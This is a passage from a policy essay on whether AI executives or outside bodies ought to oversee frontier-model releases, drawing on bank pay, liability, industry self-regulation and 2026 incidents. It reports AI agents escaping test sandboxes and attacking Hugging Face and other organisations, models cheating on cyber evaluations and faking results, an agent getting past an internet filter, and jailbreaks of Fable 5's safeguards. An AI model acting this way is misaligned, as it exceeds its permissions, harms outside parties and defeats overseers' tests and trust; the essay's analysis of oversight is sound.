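Bhagat and Bolton (2014), in *Financial crisis and bank executive incentive compensation*, are less inclined to see the losses as an honest mistake. They examined the pay and share trading of the chief executives of 14 of the largest American financial institutions from 2000 to 2008, and found that pay incentives were correlated with excessive risk-taking. In *The Wages of Failure* (2010), Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann calculated that the top five executives at Bear Stearns took out about $1.4 billion in bonuses and share sales over those years, and those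 at Lehman about $1 billion. An executive who has already taken out a fortune has less to fear from a collapse, even if the remaining shares become worthless.

Other studies reach different conclusions about shares. *CEO Compensation and Risk-Taking at Financial Firms* (Gande and Kalpathy, 2017) used emergency government loans to identify firms that had come close to insolvency. It found more risk-taking at firms whose chief executives would profit from bigger swings in the share price, as people with stock options often do. It also found weaker evidence that tying executives' wealth to the share price itself reduced solvency problems, which supports the idea that having something to lose makes an overseer careful. But *Did Executive Compensation Encourage Extreme Risk-Taking in Financial Institutions* (Kogut and Harnal), a study of 117 financial firms from 1995 to 2008, found that pay in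 shares and options made default more likely and cash bonuses made it less likely.

Banks also differ from AI companies. They borrow most of their money, and governments insure their deposits, so lenders have less reason to watch them. The median bank chief in Fahlenbrach and Stulz's study owned 0.4% of the bank, while some AI founders own much more of their companies. Still, the percentage a founder owns doesn't affect the 20% limit in the example, and the bank studies give little reason to rely on shareholdings to prevent a disaster.

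### Changing what the founder stands to lose

Lawmakers or a company's board could change the founder's incentives in several ways. The table applies some of them to the example and also includes selling shares early, which would make matters worse.

| Change to the example | The founder profits from release if the risk is below |
|---|---|
| No change | 20% |
| The founder sells $10 billion of shares after the release but before an accident | 33% |
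| After an accident, a court also takes $5 billion of the founder's other assets | 17% |
| The founder has to buy $100 billion of insurance for victims | 4% |
| The founder has to buy $1 trillion of insurance for victims | 0.5% |

Deferred pay that made the founder keep the shares for several years would prevent the early sale and bring the limit back from 33% to 20%, but no lower. Bolton, Mehran and Shapiro (2015), in *Executive Compensation and Risk Taking*, suggest tying the pay of financial firms' heads partly to the price of insuring against the firm's default, so an executive could lose money as soon as investors thought the firm had become riskier. This would help less at an AI company, because lenders worry about being repaid, so the price wouldn't reflect most of the $1 trillion of harm to strangers.

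Liability works much better if the company can pay. Suppose the founder instead owned 10% of a $4 trillion company. A release that added $50 billion to the company's value would earn the founder $5 billion, and a $1 trillion court award would cost the founder $100 billion. The highest chance of disaster the founder would accept would be just under 5%, the same as for everyone else. Lawsuits should therefore have more influence on Google DeepMind, whose parent company is worth trillions, than on a smaller company that could do the same damage. Shavell suggests extending liability to people or firms that have more money and some control over whoever causes the harm. For AI, these might include large investors.

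Compulsory insurance makes the founder pay for the risk in advance. If the risk is 1%, a fair premium for $1 trillion of cover is $10 billion, which is more than the founder could gain from the release. But no insurer could pay a $1 trillion claim. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, also finds that compulsory cover weakens a company's incentive to take care when insurers can't observe its precautions, because the company no longer has its own money at risk.

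Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each American nuclear plant operator must buy private insurance, and all of them must contribute to a shared fund if an accident at any reactor costs more than that insurance covers. The insurance and the fund together come to roughly $16 billion, and the act limits the operators' liability to about that amount. A similar fund for AI would give companies a financial reason to watch one another, but a handful of companies couldn't cover a loss of $1 trillion.

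In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, courts should add punitive damages for the catastrophe that the company risked. The company would have to pay before a catastrophe happened, while it still existed and had the means. But judges and juries would have to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been, and a company that had avoided smaller accidents by luck would pay nothing.

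Criminal penalties can deter people who don't have enough money to pay for the harm they cause. The Sanders and Casar bill would also let prosecutors charge an executive for recklessness before any accident happened. But an executive who honestly misjudged the risk, as the bank chiefs may have done, might not expect to be prosecuted.

The alternative is to let someone with no share in the $5 billion decide. A salaried official would gain nothing from an early release and might lose their job after an accident, so they would have a reason to refuse a release with a risk of only 0.1%, even though it would benefit people overall. A legislature could correct for this by setting the acceptable risk and telling the official to approve any release below it. The official would then need enough technical knowledge to estimate the risk.

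## Whether outsiders can know enough to oversee

The claim that outsiders don't know enough to oversee AI may mean that outsiders lack the skill to judge a frontier model, the access to examine it, or the speed to act before it does harm. Companies can grant access and a law can let outsiders act quickly, so only a lack of skill would be a reason to prefer executives. That problem would shrink if public bodies could hire people with the same training as those at the companies.

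### What British government testers found

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier models, in some cases before release. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A government can evidently hire some of the people AI companies want, although it may struggle to keep them.

AISI can run the same tests on models from competing companies. In spring 2026 it tested models on 95 short cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks on average, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Officials need comparisons like this to decide whether a model is unusually dangerous, and a single company can't make them for models its rivals haven't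 released.

Other findings that AISI published in 2026 were less flattering to the industry:

- In February it described an automated way to produce universal jailbreaks, which get around a model's safeguards for many kinds of request. The method worked against the best-defended systems.
- In July it reported that models had cheated in every one of its tests of cyber ability.
- In September it found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install. The Next Web reported that Astra did this in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

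A company has little commercial reason to publicise results like these about its own product.

These tests have limits. AISI ran Astra without the filters that OpenAI uses to block dangerous requests, so the 29.2% doesn't show how often the released product would attack anyone. A model that cheats by finding a shortcut can look more capable than it is. AISI also found that models do better when testers let them use more computing power, so a test that allows too little could make a dangerous model look safe. A company's own testers face the same difficulties.

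AISI also made a serious mistake. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents it was testing took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI reported 19 such cases in 122 attempts at two challenges, with no known harm, in a paper quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two of the 19 cases, says AISI had turned on live internet access and turned off the model's filters.

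So skilled testers can be careless, but a contractor working for Anthropic made much the same error. Hindustan Times reported that the contractor told the company's models they were in a simulation and left them connected to the internet. Whoever runs these tests needs better security, and the incident gives no reason to think executives would run them more safely.

### Who noticed the Hugging Face attack

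In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face learned of the problem before OpenAI did, though defenders of executive control argue that executives hear about problems first. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company didn't find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

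Both companies then brought in outsiders. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI worked with the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike, and Hugging Face with forensic specialists. OpenAI also let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examine how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

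In July, OpenAI said that two of its models were involved in the attack, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. METR later found that about 700 agents had taken part, and that roughly 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI's statement was accurate, because nearly all the agents were copies of the same two models, but it gave the public little idea of how many had taken part. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) called the attack much larger than previously believed.

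METR also checked whether OpenAI had given it a fair selection of evidence. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. Each transcript records what an agent did and how it reasoned. After METR pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a broader one, bringing the total to about 1,300. METR then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. It concluded that the agents in its data had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages.

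There was still a lot that METR could not check:

- The researchers couldn't run the main model involved, because OpenAI had locked it away from its own researchers too.
- They could ask for data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves.
- The agreed questions left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in went and how training had produced the behaviour.
- They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the material. They found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them.
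- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR wrote that, except where the report noted it, nothing OpenAI removed was important to the conclusions.

METR also needed OpenAI's goodwill. It acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this concern affected some of its wording, although it stood by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of access would not have this concern.

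Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still had not disclosed everything after the reports came out. In July, before its own investigation began, METR had recommended that independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with broader access that would let them run the models and analyse their training data. METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

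Most of METR's difficulties came from limited access and time. The exception was the amount of material, since some transcripts would fill many books and the researchers couldn't read them all. But an executive couldn't read them all either, and OpenAI's decision to work with CrowdStrike suggests that the company lacked some of the skills it needed.

### The US government's 18-day restriction

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5 with safeguards to stop it helping with cyberattacks. Amazon researchers found a way around some of the safeguards, and Amazon told the American government. On 12 June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic not to give either model to any foreign national without a licence.

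Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after the order.

The government acted quickly, within about two days of Amazon's warning, on both accounts given in Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model*. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. A source familiar with Anthropic's position told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to remove it and had heard nothing beforehand about a threat to national security.

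Their judgement of the danger is harder to defend. The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to find several software flaws and to write code that exploited one of them. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model tested could write the same code, including Anthropic's much smaller Haiku 4.5. If so, the order did little to stop attackers, who could use another model.

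Anthropic had an obvious interest in that comparison. But The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* reports that more than 100 security experts and technology executives also wrote to the government to say that other models could do similar work. They had some stake in the matter too, because they wanted Fable 5 back to defend computer systems.

A senior official blamed the export control order on Anthropic's response to the concerns, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). Trump had recently ordered a clearinghouse to review new models, and other officials complained that Anthropic had released Fable 5 before the government could set it up.

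A person close to Anthropic disputed this, telling Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, The Straits Times, 2026). If this account is correct, one part of the government cleared a model that another part restricted three days later.

Even the reason for the order was unclear. Reuters and Bloomberg both obtained Lutnick's letter. Reuters reported that he feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models. Bloomberg's report, carried by The Straits Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, said he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, but cited laws on technology that an adversary's military intelligence could use.

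An export rule was also a poor fit for the problem because it restricted users by nationality, and Americans could have exploited the same flaw. Experts told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power and might lack the authority to do so, because customers use the models remotely and don't receive a copy.

The government's technical staff seem to have coped better. Jacobs reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval* that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing unit, assessed both the original safeguards and the replacements. Anthropic says its new filter blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, although it also refuses more harmless programming requests. So the government had people who could test a safeguard, but no agreed scale of severity for judging whether a flaw justified taking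 a model away from hundreds of millions of users.

The restriction is an imperfect test of officials' competence because the government and Anthropic were already in conflict. Earlier in 2026 the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Officials may have judged the danger correctly but treated Anthropic more harshly than they would have another company, or they may have misjudged the danger for reasons that had little to do with technical knowledge.

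OpenAI also delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited access to a small group of approved partners. Altman said that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. He objected to how officials used their power, and a government could address that by publishing its criteria for choosing customers.

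### Boeing employees who certified the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, has too few engineers to do all its checks, so it relies on manufacturers' employees for some of them. In 2009 Boeing began choosing these employees itself. They reported to Boeing managers, whereas their predecessors had dealt directly with the FAA.

When the FAA began certifying the 737 MAX, it handed over 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016 it had handed over 79 of 91, according to a 2020 report by the US Department of Transportation's inspector general. An FAA office of roughly 45 people supervised the about 1,500 Boeing employees who could act for the agency.

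The Boeing 737 MAX had new software that could push the aircraft's nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. During development, Boeing made the software about four times as powerful. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but the engineers responsible for certification and the officials who set pilot training did not. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

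The House transportation committee's 2020 report on the MAX cites a 2016 company survey of Boeing's certifiers, in which 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Boeing also had a commercial reason to keep the software inconspicuous, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training before flying the MAX.

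Boeing's engineers had skill and access, but not enough independence to raise a problem that would cost their employer money. The FAA lacked the information to notice the problem without them. Boeing also had a great deal to lose, since the disaster cost it more than $20 billion.

Delegation doesn't always end this badly. From March 2009 to the end of 2018, only one passenger died in an accident on an American airline, and manufacturers' employees did much of the certification work throughout. But that record made it easy for the FAA to delegate more of its work without noticing the risk.

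### How nuclear plants inspect one another

The American nuclear industry is a more favorable example of self-policing. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December the country's electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explains that the companies expected another accident anywhere to threaten every nuclear plant in the country.

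An INPO review works roughly like this:

1. A team of INPO staff and experienced people from other plants visits for about two weeks, usually every two years.
2. The team watches the operators at work and compares the plant with the best in the industry.
3. INPO gives the plant a rating from 1 to 5.
4. The chief executives meet in private, where they learn how each other's plants have done.

A bad rating is embarrassing and can raise the plant's insurance premium. INPO has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that can close a plant.

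A typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and about one a year by the early 1990s, according to industry figures. INPO wasn't solely responsible for this improvement, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and every shutdown cost the plant's owner money.

Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests that INPO correctly identified the plant's problem but needed the regulator to make the owner act. INPO warned the owner, Philadelphia Electric, about poor management for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then took its criticisms to the company's board, and senior executives left.

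INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving a lining less than half an inch thick. INPO's reviewers and the NRC's inspectors had both visited the plant while the damage was spreading.

The public can't see INPO's ratings. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to keep INPO reports secret because the industry had supplied them voluntarily. Secrecy encourages plant staff to be candid with reviewers, but it means people who live near a plant must rely on the NRC to act on what the reviewers find.

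### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Chemical companies tried self-regulation with much weaker enforcement. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later the main American trade association made its members join Responsible Care, a programme with codes of conduct on pollution, plant safety and other subjects. Members mostly assessed their own progress.

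In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, Responsible Care, worked. They compared toxic emissions from about 3,600 plants owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996, adjusting for plant size and the type of chemicals made. Companies that polluted more than similar firms were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members also improved more slowly than non-members.

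King and Lenox think some companies joined to share the programme's good reputation without doing the work. The association had not expelled any company for breaking the codes. Outsiders couldn't easily tell the careful members from the rest, so a company gained little by being careful.

Two later studies by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that membership in the programme had mixed effects. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), they estimated that it increased a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they found that it cut the likelihood of accidents by about 69%.

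This is probably because accidents wreck a company's own equipment and injure its own staff, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If AI companies behaved the same way, they might work well together to protect their models from theft but do less to protect other people from their agents.

### What separated success from failure

| | Boeing's certifiers | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s |
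|---|---|---|---|
| Who did the checking | The manufacturer's own employees | INPO staff and people from other plants | Mostly each company itself |
| Whether one company's failure hurt the others | Not much; Airbus could win orders from Boeing | Yes; an accident could threaten every plant | Yes for major accidents, much less for routine pollution |
| The regulator's role | The FAA had to approve the aircraft but lacked important information | The NRC could close a plant | Regulators enforced pollution laws but not the programme's codes |
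| Penalty for a bad review | Certifiers feared consequences if they reported pressure | Embarrassment, higher premiums and possible closure | The association expelled nobody |
| Result | Two crashes and 346 deaths | Far fewer unplanned shutdowns, but some dangerous mistakes | More pollution than at similar plants, but fewer accidents |

All three industries had plenty of technical knowledge, so it doesn't explain these differences. INPO's reviewers didn't work for the plant they were reviewing, wanted it to do well, and could rely on insurers and the NRC to make a bad review expensive. Three cases are too few to show which of these conditions mattered most, but Peach Bottom suggests that peer pressure was not enough without the NRC.

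### Rival AI companies as reviewers

Elon Musk's plan for AI companies to test each other's models resembles INPO's reviews, since the reviewers would be skilled people from other companies. One AI company's problem can also quickly become another's, as when the government restricted Fable 5 and then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6.

But electricity companies in the 1980s mostly had local monopolies, so a plant in Ohio could help one in Pennsylvania without losing customers to it. AI companies compete for the same customers, and a scandal at one can help its rivals if it is too small to prompt new rules for all of them. INPO could also draw reviewers from dozens of companies, while reviewers of a frontier model would come from only a few, all direct competitors.

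Reviewers who work for competitors have a reason to raise false alarms, because doing so can delay a rival's model. Suppose that five of every 100 new models are dangerous, and that competitors report all five along with one in five of the safe models. Officials would then receive 24 reports, of which 19 were false. They would hold up 19 safe models if they believed every report, but if they grew tired of false alarms and ignored the reports, they would let five dangerous models through.

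Government testers could make the reports much more useful. If they judged nine out of ten reports correctly, they would stop four or five of the dangerous models and only about two of the safe ones. But testers couldn't help with a danger nobody reported. If the companies traded favours and kept quiet about three of the five dangerous models, officials would need to run their own tests to find them.

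Amazon's warning about Fable 5 combined these problems. The researchers had found a real flaw, but officials still had to decide how much it mattered. A report from a competitor without Amazon's $13 billion investment in Anthropic would have deserved more suspicion. Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to rate jailbreaks, according to Jacobs. A published scale would make it harder for a rival to exaggerate a minor flaw or for a developer to dismiss a serious one.

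Reviewers could also steal from the model they were testing. Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic accuses some Chinese companies of secretly sending its models large numbers of requests and training their own models on the answers. A week or two of authorised testing would give competitors another chance to do this. Musk would include Chinese companies among the reviewers, but American companies would probably resist giving them early access to their best models.

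A neutral organisation could reduce these risks by borrowing specialists from several companies and putting its own staff in charge, as INPO does. It could run the tests on its own computers to stop the specialists taking the model's answers back to their companies. It could also fine companies that made up problems or hid ones they had found, if a law gave it the authority. CAISI or a similar agency would then need to repeat the most important tests. It would also need a clear legal power to block a release, which the improvised use of export controls in June did not provide.

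## Conflicts of interest in practice, in companies and in government

Neutral testers and a legal power to block releases are worth having only if executives' interests affect their decisions. Experiments suggest that a conflict of interest can bias even people who are trying to be accurate, and that disclosing the conflict doesn't always help.

### How a conflict affects an honest person

In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave 98 business students the same 27 pages on a lawsuit over a road accident. Half played the plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, and half played the defendant. All of them then guessed how much a judge had awarded after reading the same material. The researchers rewarded close guesses, so nobody had a reason to exaggerate.

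In pairs that received no further instructions, the plaintiffs still guessed $21,783 more than the defendants on average, a large gap given that the judge had awarded $30,560. Other pairs first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Their average gap was only $4,676, and 4% of them failed to settle, compared with 35% of the first group.

Warning people about the bias had not worked in the researchers' earlier experiments. People who heard about it expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune.

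An AI executive reading a model's test results is in a similar position to the plaintiff, because ambiguous results may look more reassuring to someone who wants to launch. Under Anthropic's safety policy, separate internal reviewers look for weaknesses in a risk report before it reaches the chief executive. This resembles the exercise that worked in the experiment, but there the people with a stake had to find the weaknesses themselves, and reading a colleague's objections may be less effective.

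The students were playing a role for small rewards, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about AI companies. But Babcock and colleagues cite evidence that experienced trial lawyers and union negotiators may have the same bias.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

The most common remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), using 147 students and six jars of coins worth $18.16 on average. Some students were estimators, who saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more for guessing its value accurately. The others were advisers, who could examine each jar closely and suggest a value to the estimators.

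The researchers divided the advisers into three groups:

| What earned the adviser more | What the estimator knew | Average advice |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate | The adviser's incentive | $16.48 |
| A high estimate | Nothing about the incentive | $20.16 |
| A high estimate | The adviser's incentive | $24.16 |

Disclosure therefore made the biased advice about $4 higher. The estimators trusted it less, but they didn't lower their guesses enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Their average error rose from $5.14 to $6.69.

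The researchers suggest two reasons. Advisers who expect people to discount their advice may exaggerate to compensate, and they may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

One weakness of the experiment was that most people undervalued the coins, so inflated advice sometimes brought them closer to the truth. Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes a second experiment that used house prices, which the participants could judge better. Advisers who profited from high estimates suggested $236,137 on average when the estimator didn't know about this incentive, and $255,394 when the estimator did.

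Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) argues that many of those studies made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying. In medicine, and probably in AI, biased experts usually believe their own advice.

Disclosure is also less useful when the expert makes the decision. An estimator could ignore the adviser and make their own guess, but people who live near a power station can't avoid the risk when an executive releases a model that might help someone attack the station, however much they know about the executive's shares.

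### Altman's seat on OpenAI's safety committee

Nobody can rerun a company's decision with a disinterested executive in charge, so real cases are harder to interpret than experiments. Three relevant facts are what the company gave up, whether outside pressure came first and how soon the public found out. If executives made a major sacrifice without outside pressure and announced it promptly, that is good evidence that they took safety seriously.

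OpenAI's board formed its Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) reported that Altman had dismantled an earlier AI safety team weeks before. Altman, whom the previous board had briefly dismissed in 2023, was one of four directors on the committee. Five of his employees also joined, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and preparedness, according to OpenAI (2024).

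The committee's first task was to review OpenAI's safety processes within 90 days. Altman was therefore helping to judge safeguards he was responsible for, alongside people who reported to him. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, which also included Altman.

On 8 August 2024, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked OpenAI about its whistleblower protections and conflict-of-interest rules to learn whether "federal intervention may be necessary", according to The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI’s safety record* (2024). On 16 September, OpenAI announced that its Safety and Security Committee would become independent, with Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. The committee would share the full board's authority to delay a release.

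OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) lists the new members of its safety board without mentioning that Altman had left the board. The press pointed out his departure the next day in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024).

Outside pressure came before the change but may not have caused it, because the 90-day review was due to end in late August anyway. Altman gave up little by leaving the committee, since he kept his job and his board seat. The change mattered more for the committee, which could now delay a launch and no longer included company staff.

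The committee's members could still have other interests. Adam D'Angelo, who stayed on the committee, runs Quora. Quora's Poe service gives customers access to chatbots from OpenAI and its competitors.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk "below acceptable levels". Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

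The change suited Anthropic's commercial interests, since a pause would have let its competitors catch up or pull ahead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) acknowledges that the situation it describes, in which one company pauses while less careful ones continue, "has not yet arisen".

The old pledge was also weaker than it looked. GovAI says a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent protections. The first version of the policy, from 2023, limited the exception to an "extreme emergency". Anthropic broadened the exception in the second version but did little to correct people who thought the pledge was unconditional.

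The pledge also gave Anthropic a conflict of interest when it tested its own models. If a model reached the next level of capability, the company had to adopt expensive safeguards or stop, so it had an incentive to conclude that the model hadn't. Removing the pledge reduced this incentive. Anthropic now publishes risk reports in which it can admit a high level of risk even when it decides to proceed, although it still decides what to disclose in most of them.

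GovAI's researchers disliked the change at first but came to accept much of Anthropic's reasoning, which makes it less likely that the reasoning was only an excuse. But they thought Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much, for example by requiring the board to approve the release of its most capable models.

Anthropic did well on disclosure: it published the new policy on the day it took effect, with a record of the changes. The researchers had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause under the old pledge. Nine months after dropping that pledge, the company paused the general release of new advanced models, though no pledge clearly required it to.

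### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. On 18 August, the company said it had paused for two weeks some reinforcement learning, training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on 30 July. Its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some dating back to April. A month later it said it had stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

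OpenAI stopped more of its work in September. On 20 September, an agent in training got past a filter that restricted its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. By 25 September, the company had said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, such as a web browser. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites.

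The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what it had permission to do. The public learned of the decision from this report, before OpenAI explained its policy in November.

The table compares these decisions with the earlier ones.

| Decision | Cost to the company | What came first | How the public found out |
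|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI puts Altman on its safety committee, May 2024 | Very little | Employees' anger over the earlier safety team | OpenAI announced it |
| Altman leaves the committee, September 2024 | Little, though the committee could now delay a launch | Questions from members of Congress | From a list of members that left him out |
| Anthropic drops its pledge, February 2026 | None; it avoided a possible future cost | Concern about competitors | Anthropic published the new policy |
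| OpenAI pauses some training, August 2026 | At least two weeks of that training | The attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI announced it after it had begun |
| Anthropic pauses some training, August 2026 | Several weeks of that training | Break-ins at three organisations | Anthropic announced it after it had begun |
| OpenAI widens its pause, September 2026 | Much of the work on its most capable models | More incidents involving its agents | OpenAI announced it within five days of the latest one |
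| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | A planned product launch | The same series of incidents | A newspaper reported it |
| Anthropic pauses releases, November 2026 | Delayed sales and a later start to training | Public criticism, but no incident, according to Amodei | Anthropic announced it |

### What the eight decisions show

The last five decisions count in the executives' favour, because in each one a company gave up time or revenue for safety, which is hard to explain if executives care only about money. The seat on the committee and the dropped pledge count against them, because the seat left decisions with executives and dropping the pledge gave them more freedom. Altman's departure from the committee was an improvement, but it came after questions from Congress, and he gave up little by leaving.

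Four of the five costly decisions came after a company's own systems had caused trouble outside the company. After the summer's break-ins, another incident might have led to lawsuits, lost customers or new laws, so a selfish executive might also have paused. The November pause is the best evidence in the executives' favor because no incident prompted it, but Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time and had a commercial reason to look responsible.

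The record on disclosure is worse. Hugging Face told the public about the July attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Anthropic disclosed its break-ins more than three months after the first test began, and the public didn't hear about OpenAI's agents probing government websites until late September. Some of these delays may have happened because a company failed to notice a problem. Executives would not have been hiding the problem in those cases, but the failure to notice it would still be a reason to doubt their oversight.

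Eight decisions are too few to establish how executives usually behave. Even if all eight had been good and randomly sampled, the usual statistical test couldn't rule out that executives get almost a third of such decisions wrong. The sample also isn't random, since it covers only two companies, the decisions at each influenced one another, and outsiders can't count how often executives quietly overruled a safety team or quietly cancelled a dangerous project.

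The cases also don't show what a disinterested overseer would have decided. Such an overseer might have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra sooner, or might have approved it. To compare the two kinds of overseer, a company could give the same risk report to its executives and to a panel with no stake in the company, and record both decisions before either group saw the other's. After 50 releases, the results would be more informative than any executive's statements about their motives.

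### David Sacks's investments

Executives and investors who take government jobs become subject to a federal criminal law on conflicts of interest that doesn't apply when they run their own companies. The law, section 208 of title 18 of the US Code, forbids officials to participate personally and substantially in matters that affect their own finances. The government can waive the ban if it decides that an official's interest is "not so substantial" that it is likely to affect their work.

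David Sacks needed waivers when he became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. He kept working at Craft Ventures, a venture capital firm where he was a partner. He could do both jobs because he was a "special government employee", a category for people who serve up to 130 days a year.

According to the White House's first waiver, from March 2025, Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency-related investments before he started, of which at least $85 million was his. A second waiver covered AI.

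In *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends* (2025), the New York Times counted 708 technology investments that David Sacks had kept, including at least 449 in AI-linked companies that his policies might help. His public filings did not give the exact value of those stakes or say when he sold others, so readers couldn't work out whether he had profited from the job.

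Sacks rejected the article. His spokeswoman said that he had followed the rules, that the Office of Government Ethics had told him to sell some kinds of AI investment but not others, and that government service had cost him money. The last claim is plausible, because special government employees who sell assets to avoid a conflict can't postpone the tax on any profit, as other officials usually can.

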